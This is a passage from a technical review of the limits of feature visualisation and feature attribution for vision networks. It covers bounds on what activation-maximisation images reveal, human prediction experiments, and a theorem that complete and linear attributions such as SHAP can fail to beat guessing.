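Here the condition holds for every L of 10/3 or more, which is the slope of the two ramps.

With L = 2, the ramps are too steep, so the visualisation becomes informative. A user who predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible activations is off by at most 0.1 between the two extremes. The largest error, 0.2, occurs at the ends of the input range, x = 0 and x = 1.

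Theorem 4 gives a second bound for this situation, which contradicts these figures. Under this bound, every decoder errs by at least L times the larger of the two distances from an extreme to the nearest end of the range. In the example that is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, twice the worst-case error of the decoder just described. The proof constructs two permitted functions that differ by 0.4 at an end of the range, but the theorem's statement omits the division by two that the two-function lemma requires. The corrected bound is 0.2, which the decoder achieves exactly. The two functions must also stay between f_min and f_max, so the corrected bound cannot exceed half of f_max − f_min.

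Whether the activation is above or below the midpoint is also easier to determine with L = 2. The user can answer correctly for every input except those between 0.45 and 0.55. Geirhos and colleagues summarise this case as possible "only for small L", and Theorem 5 proves that it is impossible under the same condition as the first part of Theorem 4. To guarantee a correct answer for every input, L must be even smaller than that condition suggests. The range of undecided inputs disappears only at L = 5/3, the lowest value at which the activation can rise from 0 to 1 between the unit's two extremes.

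The assumption helps much less for photographs. If the activations run from 0 to 1, L must be at least 1, because no colour value can change by more than 1. Suppose that a photograph differs from x_max by 0.9 in one colour value and from x_min by 0.9 in another. Even with L = 1, the unit's activation for that photograph could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. With L = 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Differences of this size are hard to avoid among 150,528 colour values.

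A network with a low L is also harder to fool with small changes to an image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained by other researchers to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in each colour value. Its units responded more similarly to photographs and visualisations than those of an ordinary network, and a few photographs even activated some units slightly more than the visualisation did. But when Geirhos and colleagues added computations to one layer, they could still make the visualisations of its units nearly identical, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent. Resistance to changes of 4/255 evidently does not ensure that a visualisation represents images that differ from it by much more.

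### Affine units

An affine unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and adds a constant. With two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂ + c.

Few assumptions are stronger, yet Theorem 6 shows that the visualisation can still leave the worst error at half the range. Suppose that the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0). The two planes

f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 1 − x₂

both have these extremes. At (1, 1), however, f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. Each plane has its extremes along a whole edge of the square, but mixing in a little of the other plane removes these ties. For example, 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99 both have unique extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their activations at (1, 1) are 0.99 and 0.01. Theorem 7 uses the same planes to show that a user cannot tell whether the activation at (1, 1) is above or below the midpoint.

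The search always ends at a corner, because an affine unit is maximised by setting each input to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative, whatever the weight's size. The visualisation therefore shows the sign of every weight, but the two activations give only the sum of the weights' absolute values, f_max − f_min. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, almost all the information about the weights remains unknown.

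The same reasoning reveals a mistake in the proof of Theorem 6, where Geirhos and colleagues claim that the unit can be recovered exactly whenever its minimum is at (0, 0). This is false if the maximum is at (1, 1). The units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both run from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem remains true because it does not cover this case, but the impossibility extends further than the theorem states.

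With a single input, the two extremes are points on a straight line, which they determine. If the activation is 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, then f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x everywhere. For a constant unit, f_min and f_max are equal and give the activation for every input. These are the two cases of exact recovery in Theorem 8. Geirhos and colleagues take the contrast as a hint that a visualisation reveals either everything about every function in a class or hardly anything about any of them. The example with L = 2 lies in between, because the visualisation reduces the worst error from 0.5 to 0.2 but does not determine the unit.

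### How regularisation can reveal the weights

In the affine case, the visualisation hides the sizes of the weights because the only restriction on the image is that each value must lie between 0 and 1. A limit on the image's overall magnitude, such as the one Erhan and colleagues used, changes the result. For an affine unit f(x) = w · x + b, the image of magnitude ρ with the highest activation points in the same direction as the weights:

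x_max = ρw/‖w‖.

With ρ = 1, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ no longer share a visualisation. Their strongest inputs are about (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99). The activations at the two extremes supply the remaining information:

w = (f_max − f_min) x_max / (2ρ²) and b = (f_max + f_min)/2.

This determines the unit completely, for any number of inputs. Geirhos and colleagues remark that their negative results for affine units depend on the inputs being bounded, and that regularisation could make prediction reliable even with bounded inputs. One way is to subtract a penalty λ‖x‖² from the activation. The best image is then w/(2λ), provided it lies within the permitted range. With λ = 1, the two units have visualisations (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), and doubling these recovers the weights.

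For other units, regularisation reveals less. If a search maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R is any smooth penalty, and ends at an image x* inside the permitted range, then

∇f(x*) = λ∇R(x*).

A user who knows the penalty can thus calculate the unit's gradient at the visualisation. An affine unit has the same gradient everywhere, so this is all they need to predict its responses. For any other unit, the gradient gives only a linear approximation around one image. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, the approximation is off by at most (β/2)‖x − x*‖². With β = 0.1, this bound is 0.05 at a distance of 1 but 5 at a distance of 10, where it is useless for activations between 0 and 1. A nearly linear unit is therefore predictable only if it remains nearly linear from the visualisation to the photographs of interest.

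In practice, people look at a regularised visualisation without calculating gradients from it, so they may mistake an effect of the penalty for a property of the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the image that maximises f(x) − λR(x) as the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)), in which the penalty acts as an assumption about what images normally look like. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels favours a smooth image even if the unit responds to fine texture.

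The random shifts that Olah and colleagues used can also discard information about an affine unit. The search then maximises the average response of many shifted copies of the weights, and averaging blurs their fine detail. Two units that differ only in that detail can end up with almost the same visualisation. Remark 2 therefore supports relying on a visualisation of an affine unit made with a simple, known penalty, but it does not show that regularised visualisations are reliable in general.

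### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

Geirhos and colleagues inferred from their theorems that simpler units should be easier to interpret from their visualisations, and tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had earlier measured how well people could use visualisations of these units to tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones.

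For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started from the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran 512 steps of activation maximisation from each. At every step they measured the angle between successive gradients. In a perfectly linear unit the gradient never changes direction, so all the angles are zero. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.36 (p = .001) when the angles were averaged over only the first steps. The correlation weakened as the average included later steps.

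They also measured how far the search path deviated from a straight line between the photograph and the final image. This deviation did not correlate with interpretability (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in ranks, and they found it after examining many path lengths.

Moreover, the angles depend only on the direction of the gradient, not its size, so they do not measure linearity in the sense of the theorems. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs and always rises with that sum, but stays close to zero before it jumps. The unit's gradient always points the same way, so its angles would be zero, but interpolating between its extremes would not predict its activations. The experiment is some evidence that people understand units better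 if the same pattern keeps increasing the activation, but it does not guarantee that they can predict the activation.

### Architectures with more predictable units

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building the required structure into the network, instead of hoping that training produces simple units, or departing radically from activation maximisation.

B-cos networks replace ordinary neurons with units that respond strongly only when the input resembles their weights. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the formula

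f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵ · x,

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number chosen in advance. If B is 1, the unit is linear. If B is 2, an input of length one with a cosine of 0.5 has an activation of 0.25, half that of the linear unit. Among inputs of a given length, the activation is highest when the input points in the direction of ŵ. A visualisation at fixed magnitude would therefore reveal ŵ, and a user who knew B could calculate the response to every other input. This is a non-linear unit that a single image determines completely.

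The guarantee does not carry over to a deep network of such units. For each input x, the network is equivalent to multiplying x by a single matrix W(x), but this matrix changes with x. *FaCT* (2025) uses this equivalence to calculate exactly how much each concept inside a network contributes to an output and to show where in the image the concept comes from. Each explanation is exact for one input only, and knowing W(x) for a visualisation does not give the matrix for a photograph. ReLU networks can also be rewritten this way, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes, but their matrices do not generally show which patterns the units are aligned with.

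Bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the inputs and apply no further non-linearity, allow a more complete description. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that any output of such a layer can be written as

f(x) = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + … + λ_d(v_d · x)².

The eigenvectors v₁ to v_d are perpendicular patterns of length one, and their eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d give the strength and sign of each pattern's effect. Among inputs of length one, the activation is highest at the pattern with the largest eigenvalue and lowest at the pattern with the smallest.

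Activation maximisation and minimisation would thus find two of the patterns and miss the rest. With three inputs and extreme eigenvalues of 1 and −1, the activation at the remaining pattern could be anything from −1 to 1, so the worst error is again half the range. The full list of patterns and eigenvalues reproduces the output exactly for every input. A shorter list may be enough, because omitting eigenvalues smaller than ε in size changes the output by less than ε for any input of length one.

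Pearce and colleagues calculated the patterns directly from the weights of small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke in different positions and to its lower curve. In another test, the network had to recognise images similar to either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A single pattern with a large eigenvalue revealed this rule without access to the training data.

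These results come from networks with one bilinear layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which develops the same approach, acknowledges that the approach requires a different architecture and that the number of first-layer patterns grows exponentially with the number of layers. Changing the architecture seems to have little effect on performance. Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers matched the loss of those with ordinary layers for the same training time, and had slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

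A guarantee can also cover just the last step of a network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) looks for a minimal set of concept activations that fixes the predicted class, whatever the values of the other activations. It requires the next layer to be linear and the activations to be bounded, for instance between 0 and 1. One can then test each set by giving every other activation the value least favourable to the prediction. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the method must estimate their bounds from samples, which makes the guarantee only statistical.

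### Describing more than the peak

Other recent methods keep the architecture and change what the user sees. Some aim mainly for clearer pictures: Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, use distribution matching to reduce the repetitive patterns and artefacts that make visualisations hard to recognise. Zhou and colleagues go further and replace the single best image with samples from the distribution

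q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βf(x)),

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the samples favour high activations.

In principle, this distribution contains far more information than a peak does. Someone who knew p and q exactly could calculate log(q(x)/p(x))/β, which equals f(x) plus a constant, for every natural image. The hump and the spike, which have the same peak, would produce different distributions. In practice, the user sees only a few samples, and a learned image generator replaces p.

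Zhou and colleagues showed four human raters sets of four images for each of 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model. The raters scored how clearly the images conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampled images averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for images from MACO, a form of activation maximisation. The raters did not have to predict activations, so the study does not establish that the samples make a feature's responses more predictable.

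Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do prove a guarantee about responses, for explanations that describe a unit by a concept such as "cat". They measure how closely a unit matches each concept on a set of images drawn at random, and the guarantee limits how far these measurements can be from the true values for the whole distribution. If the unit and the concepts are each either on or off, and the measure is the share of images on which they agree, the error for all concepts in a finite set C is at most

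√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of images. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 percentage points. This requires no assumption about the unit's shape, because the images are a random sample of the inputs that the guarantee covers and not the unit's extremes.

A high rate of agreement can still be uninformative. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, a unit is on for 5 per cent of images and agrees with a concept on 96 per cent. Always predicting "off" would be right 95 per cent of the time, and the concept is present in only 60 per cent of the images for which the unit is on. That 60 per cent figure can be estimated only from the images for which the unit is on. There are about 500 of these among the 10,000, so the margin of error grows to about 10 percentage points.

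## Tests of visualisations on trained networks and human observers

The theorems show that a visualisation guarantees very little, but a method without a guarantee may still work well on the networks that people train. Researchers have tested this on unaltered networks by comparing how a network processes visualisations and photographs, and by measuring how well people predict a unit's activations after seeing its visualisation.

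### The path-similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate largely the same hidden units as a photograph of a cat. Photographs of one class share features, such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units.

They tested this on Inception-V1, using Olah and colleagues' method to visualise units in the last layer. These units suit the test because each represents a known class. They picked ten of the 1,000 classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

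For every layer, they measured the similarity of two images by the Spearman correlation of their activations. This ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and then correlates the ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. They averaged the correlations for three types of pair:

- r_same: two photographs of the same class, such as two cats;
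- r_diff: two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane;
- r_vis: a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.

They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A score of 1 means visualisations are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means they are no more similar than photographs of other classes. For example, if the correlation were 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between visualisations and photographs of their class, the score would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The researchers used only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing all photographs from different classes across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years.

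The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to its visualisations as to photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images.

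### Can a visualisation fail the check and still be right?

The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because the correlation gives every activation in a layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the class unit. Suppose a layer has six units and the class unit depends only on unit 1.

| Activation of | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
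| Photograph | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Visualisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both images activate unit 1 most, so the visualisation correctly shows what drives the class unit, but the Spearman correlation is −0.14. In a real network, the other units might respond to the sofas and gardens in photographs of cats. A visualisation can omit these, which Olah and colleagues regard as an advantage. Layout could also lower the correlation, which compares activations position by position. Visualisations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, whereas a photograph may show one object in one place.

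Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture. They object to the low scores in the middle layers and above, where Olah and colleagues had described units as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. Low scores in these layers are a more serious problem for the method, but the correlation does not show whether the units that differ are the ones that matter for the classification. Weighting each activation by its effect on the class unit would help to settle this.

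The rescaled score is also sensitive to small changes in r_vis in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes. If r_same and r_diff differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in r_vis moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers.

They describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. For instance, a realistic visualisation of cows on grass could pass even if the unit responded only to the grass. But the six-unit example suggests that a trustworthy visualisation can fail the check, so a low score is better treated as a warning than as proof that the explanation is wrong.

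### Are visualisations just unusual images?

Visualisations look so unlike photographs that a small classifier trained by Geirhos and colleagues distinguished them with 99.49 per cent accuracy, even when it saw unfinished visualisations. Perhaps any unusual image would get a low similarity score.

After a reviewer raised the possibility, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity explained the low scores. They recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original data, but standard models are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, activations for photographs of the same class in these datasets were still far more similar to each other than activations for visualisations were to those for photographs. If unfamiliarity explained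 the low scores, the activations for these photographs should also have been much less similar.

This control is weaker than it looks because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, and these may share whatever makes them unusual. The original check compares a visualisation with a familiar photograph, so comparing drawings with ordinary photographs of the same class would be a closer test.

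Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations may be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO images are. That would explain the low scores, but it would also make visualisations less informative about how a network processes photographs.

### Newer visualisation methods and networks

The check covered one method and one network, which was then about a decade old. Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might give different results, and recommend running the check on every new visualisation method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related measure for three newer networks, FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2. Its plausibility score uses the network's intermediate layers to measure how far a visualisation is from photographs of its class. The work also notes that a method that relies on a learned model of real images will inevitably do well on such scores, because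 the model forces its pictures to look natural. Such a method could do well on the path-similarity check for the same reason, regardless of what its pictures revealed about the unit.

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, builds this kind of similarity into the search. For each channel in several layers, it matches the visualisation's distribution of activations to that of a set of reference images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. The reference images are photographs of the class when the method visualises a class unit, and the image patches that most activate the unit when it visualises a hidden one.

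Görgün and colleagues also tested whether a network assigns its own visualisations to the correct class. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly for VITAL, for the method of Olah and colleagues, and for MACO.

| Network | Olah and colleagues | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 100.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 |

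The low figures are surprising because activation maximisation explicitly raises the output for the intended class. Evidently, the images often raise the output for another class even more. In one example, ResNet-50 classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef as the second-ranked class.

VITAL's high scores may depend heavily on the reference photographs, so they do not show that its pictures faithfully represent the unit. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to the references for ResNet-50, the network still classified 99.9 per cent of the resulting images correctly. But CLIP, a separate model used as a check, recognised only 47.3 per cent of them, down from 66.6 per cent. The unit was the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the change in references.

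### People choosing between two photographs

Experiments with people test the user's expectation more directly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that activate a channel of Inception-V1 most and least strongly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

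Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and in 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. With photographs, they were also more confident and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any images to guide them, they performed close to chance. The margins are two standard errors. This first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 replicated the results.

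If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, 82 per cent accuracy would correspond to knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and 92 per cent to knowing it in 84 per cent. The visualisations clearly gave participants some information, though less than photographs did.

Accuracy fell sharply when participants saw only one strongly activating image, to 65 ± 5 per cent for visualisations and 73 ± 4 per cent for photographs. Expertise made no significant difference. Using channels chosen for being easy to interpret did not help significantly either, so the result does not seem to depend on an unlucky selection of units.

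Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs may work better because the network processes visualisations differently. A simpler explanation is that participants could often succeed by matching similar pictures, since the guide and question photographs came from the same collection and both had extreme activations. This advantage is fair if the user wants to know how the network responds to photographs.

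### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Participants could pass that test by recognising a general resemblance without knowing which part of a photograph mattered. If synthesised images isolate what causes a response, as Olah and colleagues argued, they should be especially helpful for identifying that part.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1, and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in a different place on each. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. They were split into five groups of 50, and each group saw a different set of guiding images, or none.

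| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Visualisations | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with visualisations | 66 to 67% |

(The abstract gives 68 per cent for visualisations.) All the guides helped slightly, but visualisations did not help significantly more than the others. Participants could have achieved much of this accuracy without a guide, since always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, as would always choosing the copy where the square covered the more uniform area. The two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruited participants, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

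Newer visualisations may do better. Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people to predict how changes such as covering part of an image affect units of ResNet-50. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the method of Olah and colleagues. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. All three scores are far above those of 2021, but the units and the network were different. Without a score for people who saw no visualisation, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from easier questions.

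In another study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 participants rated how well visualisations of hidden units matched the patches that most activate those units, and they also preferred VITAL. VITAL uses such patches as its references, so this result provides little evidence about whether its pictures help people predict other activations.

### Larger and more accurate networks

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, perhaps because each unit needs to represent fewer things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by having participants choose between two photographs, as before, for nine networks, with at least 63 participants per network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and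 others on 400 million.

None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Participants who saw photographs were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and visualisations were always less helpful. With visualisations, scores tended to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately. The clearest exception was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input, whose visualisations helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still less than photographs did.

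Researchers now often study features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few patterns. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the photographs that most activate such a feature are often not enough to understand it, especially in early layers. The feature may respond to a single small patch, and the whole photograph doesn't show which one. The paper therefore shows the patches themselves.

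Human tests are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automated score that correlates well with human measurements. The score makes large comparisons feasible, but its agreement with those measurements does not show that people can predict a unit's responses to kinds of images that were not in the tests.

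### Why success in these tests does not contradict the theorems

Under Theorem 2, no decoder is guaranteed to tell from a visualisation whether an activation is above or below the midpoint. The 82 per cent accuracy is compatible with this because the theorem covers every unit that could have the same visualisation, whereas the experiment covers only units in one trained network. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, a person's way of reading visualisations may suit those units and still fail for others.

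Suppose that participants choose correctly in 82 per cent of trials for a unit f. If visualisations are separate from photographs, there can be another unit f′ with the same visualisation but the opposite responses to photographs:

f′(x) = f_min + f_max − f(x), for every photograph x.

Participants would see the same visualisation and the same pairs of photographs, so they would give the same answers. For f′ they would be right only 18 per cent of the time, and their average accuracy over the two units would be 50 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues say that an observer who does better than chance in one case would do worse than chance in the other. Theorem 2 alone guarantees only one wrong prediction, so this stronger claim depends on the separation between visualisations and photographs.

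The reversal does not work if the guide consists of photographs, because a unit with the opposite responses would have different top photographs and participants would see the difference. The objection therefore applies less to the 92 per cent accuracy with photographs, although two units can still share their top photographs and respond differently to the rest.

The experiments provide some evidence that fully reversed units are uncommon in Inception-V1, since average accuracy would otherwise have been close to 50 per cent. In the test with covered images, participants scored clearly below chance for only one unit. The visualisations may not have caused even that result, because scores for most units were similar whichever guide participants saw.

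The task was also much easier than the one in the theorem. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs with extreme activations to find the best performance people could achieve, and participants knew that one of the two was strongly activating. A user who could recognise the ten strongest and the ten weakest of 1,000 photographs, but had to guess about the other 980, would score 100 per cent if each question paired one of the strongest with one of the weakest. The same user would be right only (20 + 490)/1,000 = 51 per cent of the time if asked whether a randomly chosen photograph is above or below the midpoint.

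Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a similar drop when they made the photographs in the question slightly less extreme. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, taking the more strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations. Only about 1% of photographs activate a unit more strongly than that, but accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance, from an already fairly low level. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The units people understood best in the easy version were not always the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

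## Why complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing

Feature attributions avoid the gap between visualisations and photographs because they describe a model's output at the example that interests the user. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee to show even how the output would respond to small changes in that example. If the function class is rich enough, any rule for inferring the model's local behaviour from the attribution scores is, in the worst case, no better than guessing without them.

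### What completeness and linearity require

Let aⱼ(f) be the score a method gives feature j for the model f at the example x, and let a(f) be the list of all these scores. Let B be a random input from the baseline distribution, and let E denote the average over such inputs. If the baseline is a single input, B always equals it.

A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output at the example and the average output on the baseline:

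a₁(f) + a₂(f) + … + a_p(f) = f(x) − E[f(B)].

Linearity concerns additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_p(z_p).

A method is linear if the score it gives feature j in an additive model is the score it would give j if fⱼ were the whole model. The model itself need not be linear, since the functions fⱼ can have any shape.

Elsewhere, linearity often means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. That property is too weak for the theorem. For example, a method could divide f(x) − E[f(B)] equally among all the features. It would be complete and linear in this weaker sense, but it would give a feature that the model ignores the same score as every other feature. Linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense also requires that ignored features score zero.

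Completeness and linearity together determine every score in an additive model. If fⱼ were the whole model, feature j would be its only feature, and completeness would require the score of j to equal the entire difference between the example and the baseline. By linearity, j keeps this score in the additive model:

aⱼ(f) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Bⱼ)].

One could relax linearity to require only that the score of j depend on no function except fⱼ. A method could then add a fixed amount to each score, as long as these amounts summed to zero. But the amounts would be the same for every model, so they would carry no information about any particular model.

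Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy this formula. In SHAP, switching feature j from its baseline value to its value in the example changes an additive model's output by fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(Bⱼ), whichever features have already switched, so the average over all orders is the same amount. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of fⱼ from Bⱼ to xⱼ, which also gives fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(Bⱼ). The two methods disagreed about x₁²x₂ because its features interact. For the additive model x₁² + 3x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the example (2, 3), both give scores of 4 and 9.

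The gradient of this model at the example is 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Each number is the slope of that feature's own function, so the gradient is linear. But the two numbers add up to 7, not 13, so the gradient isn't complete and the theorem doesn't cover it.

For additive models, a complete and linear score for feature j is exactly how much the output would fall, on average, if the feature took a value from the baseline instead of its value in the example. The score depends only on the value of fⱼ at the example and its average over the baseline, so it gives no information about how fⱼ changes close to xⱼ.

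### Inference from scores as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond if feature j varied within the neighbourhood [xⱼ − δ, xⱼ + δ] while the other features stayed the same. The user has two hypotheses about the output there, for instance that it rises as the feature rises (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). Let F₀ be the set of models in the function class for which the null hypothesis is true, and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true.

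A test h takes the scores and returns the probability h(a) of deciding in favour of the alternative. It can be a formula, a trained algorithm or a person, including someone who tosses a coin when in doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by two guarantees:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(a(f)) over all models f in F₀,

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(a(f)) over all models f in F₁.

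In the theorem, sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values, whereas in medicine they are usually averages, such as the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears. A specificity of 0.9 in the theorem means that for every rising model in the class, the test gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 0.9.

A user who ignores the scores chooses the alternative with some fixed probability q. The specificity is then 1 − q and the sensitivity is q, so they always sum to one. Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A test that is always right has a sum of two. The scores are useful by this standard only if some test based on them has a sum greater than one.

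Theorem 3.3 rules this out. Under two assumptions, every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

### The two assumptions

One assumption is that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood:

P(Bⱼ < xⱼ − δ or Bⱼ > xⱼ + δ) > 0.

If the baseline is a single input, its value for feature j must differ from the example's by more than δ. If the baseline is the training data, only some of the data needs to differ by more than δ, which is almost always true when δ is small.

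The other assumption is that the function class is rich enough. Let g be any behaviour in the neighbourhood that one of the hypotheses allows. The class must contain additive models with

fⱼ(z) = g(z) for xⱼ − δ ≤ z ≤ xⱼ + δ,

where fⱼ continues outside the neighbourhood in straight pieces, with whatever slopes one chooses. If g itself consists of straight pieces, so does the whole of fⱼ, and some ReLU network computes it exactly, by the result of Arora and colleagues that the proofs about visualisations also used.

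The proof holds even though real networks are rarely additive, because the class may also contain any number of other models. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over the class, so adding models can lower them but never raise them. For the same reason, the proof doesn't depend on the scores a method gives to models whose features interact.

### A rising and a falling model with the same score

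Consider two models with a single feature, and let the example be x = 0.5, the radius δ = 0.1 and the baseline 0. Between 0.4 and 0.6, one model rises with slope 1 and the other falls with slope −1. Both output 0 at x = 0.5, so by completeness the feature's score in each model is f(0.5) − f(0) = −f(0).

The point 0 lies outside the neighbourhood, so f(0) can take any value, with a straight line connecting it to the rest of the function. The table shows the results for f(0) = 0 and f(0) = −2, and for a model that stays flat in the neighbourhood.

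| Behaviour near x | f(0) | f(0.2) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Rising | −2 | −1.05 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Flat | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falling | −2 | −0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 |

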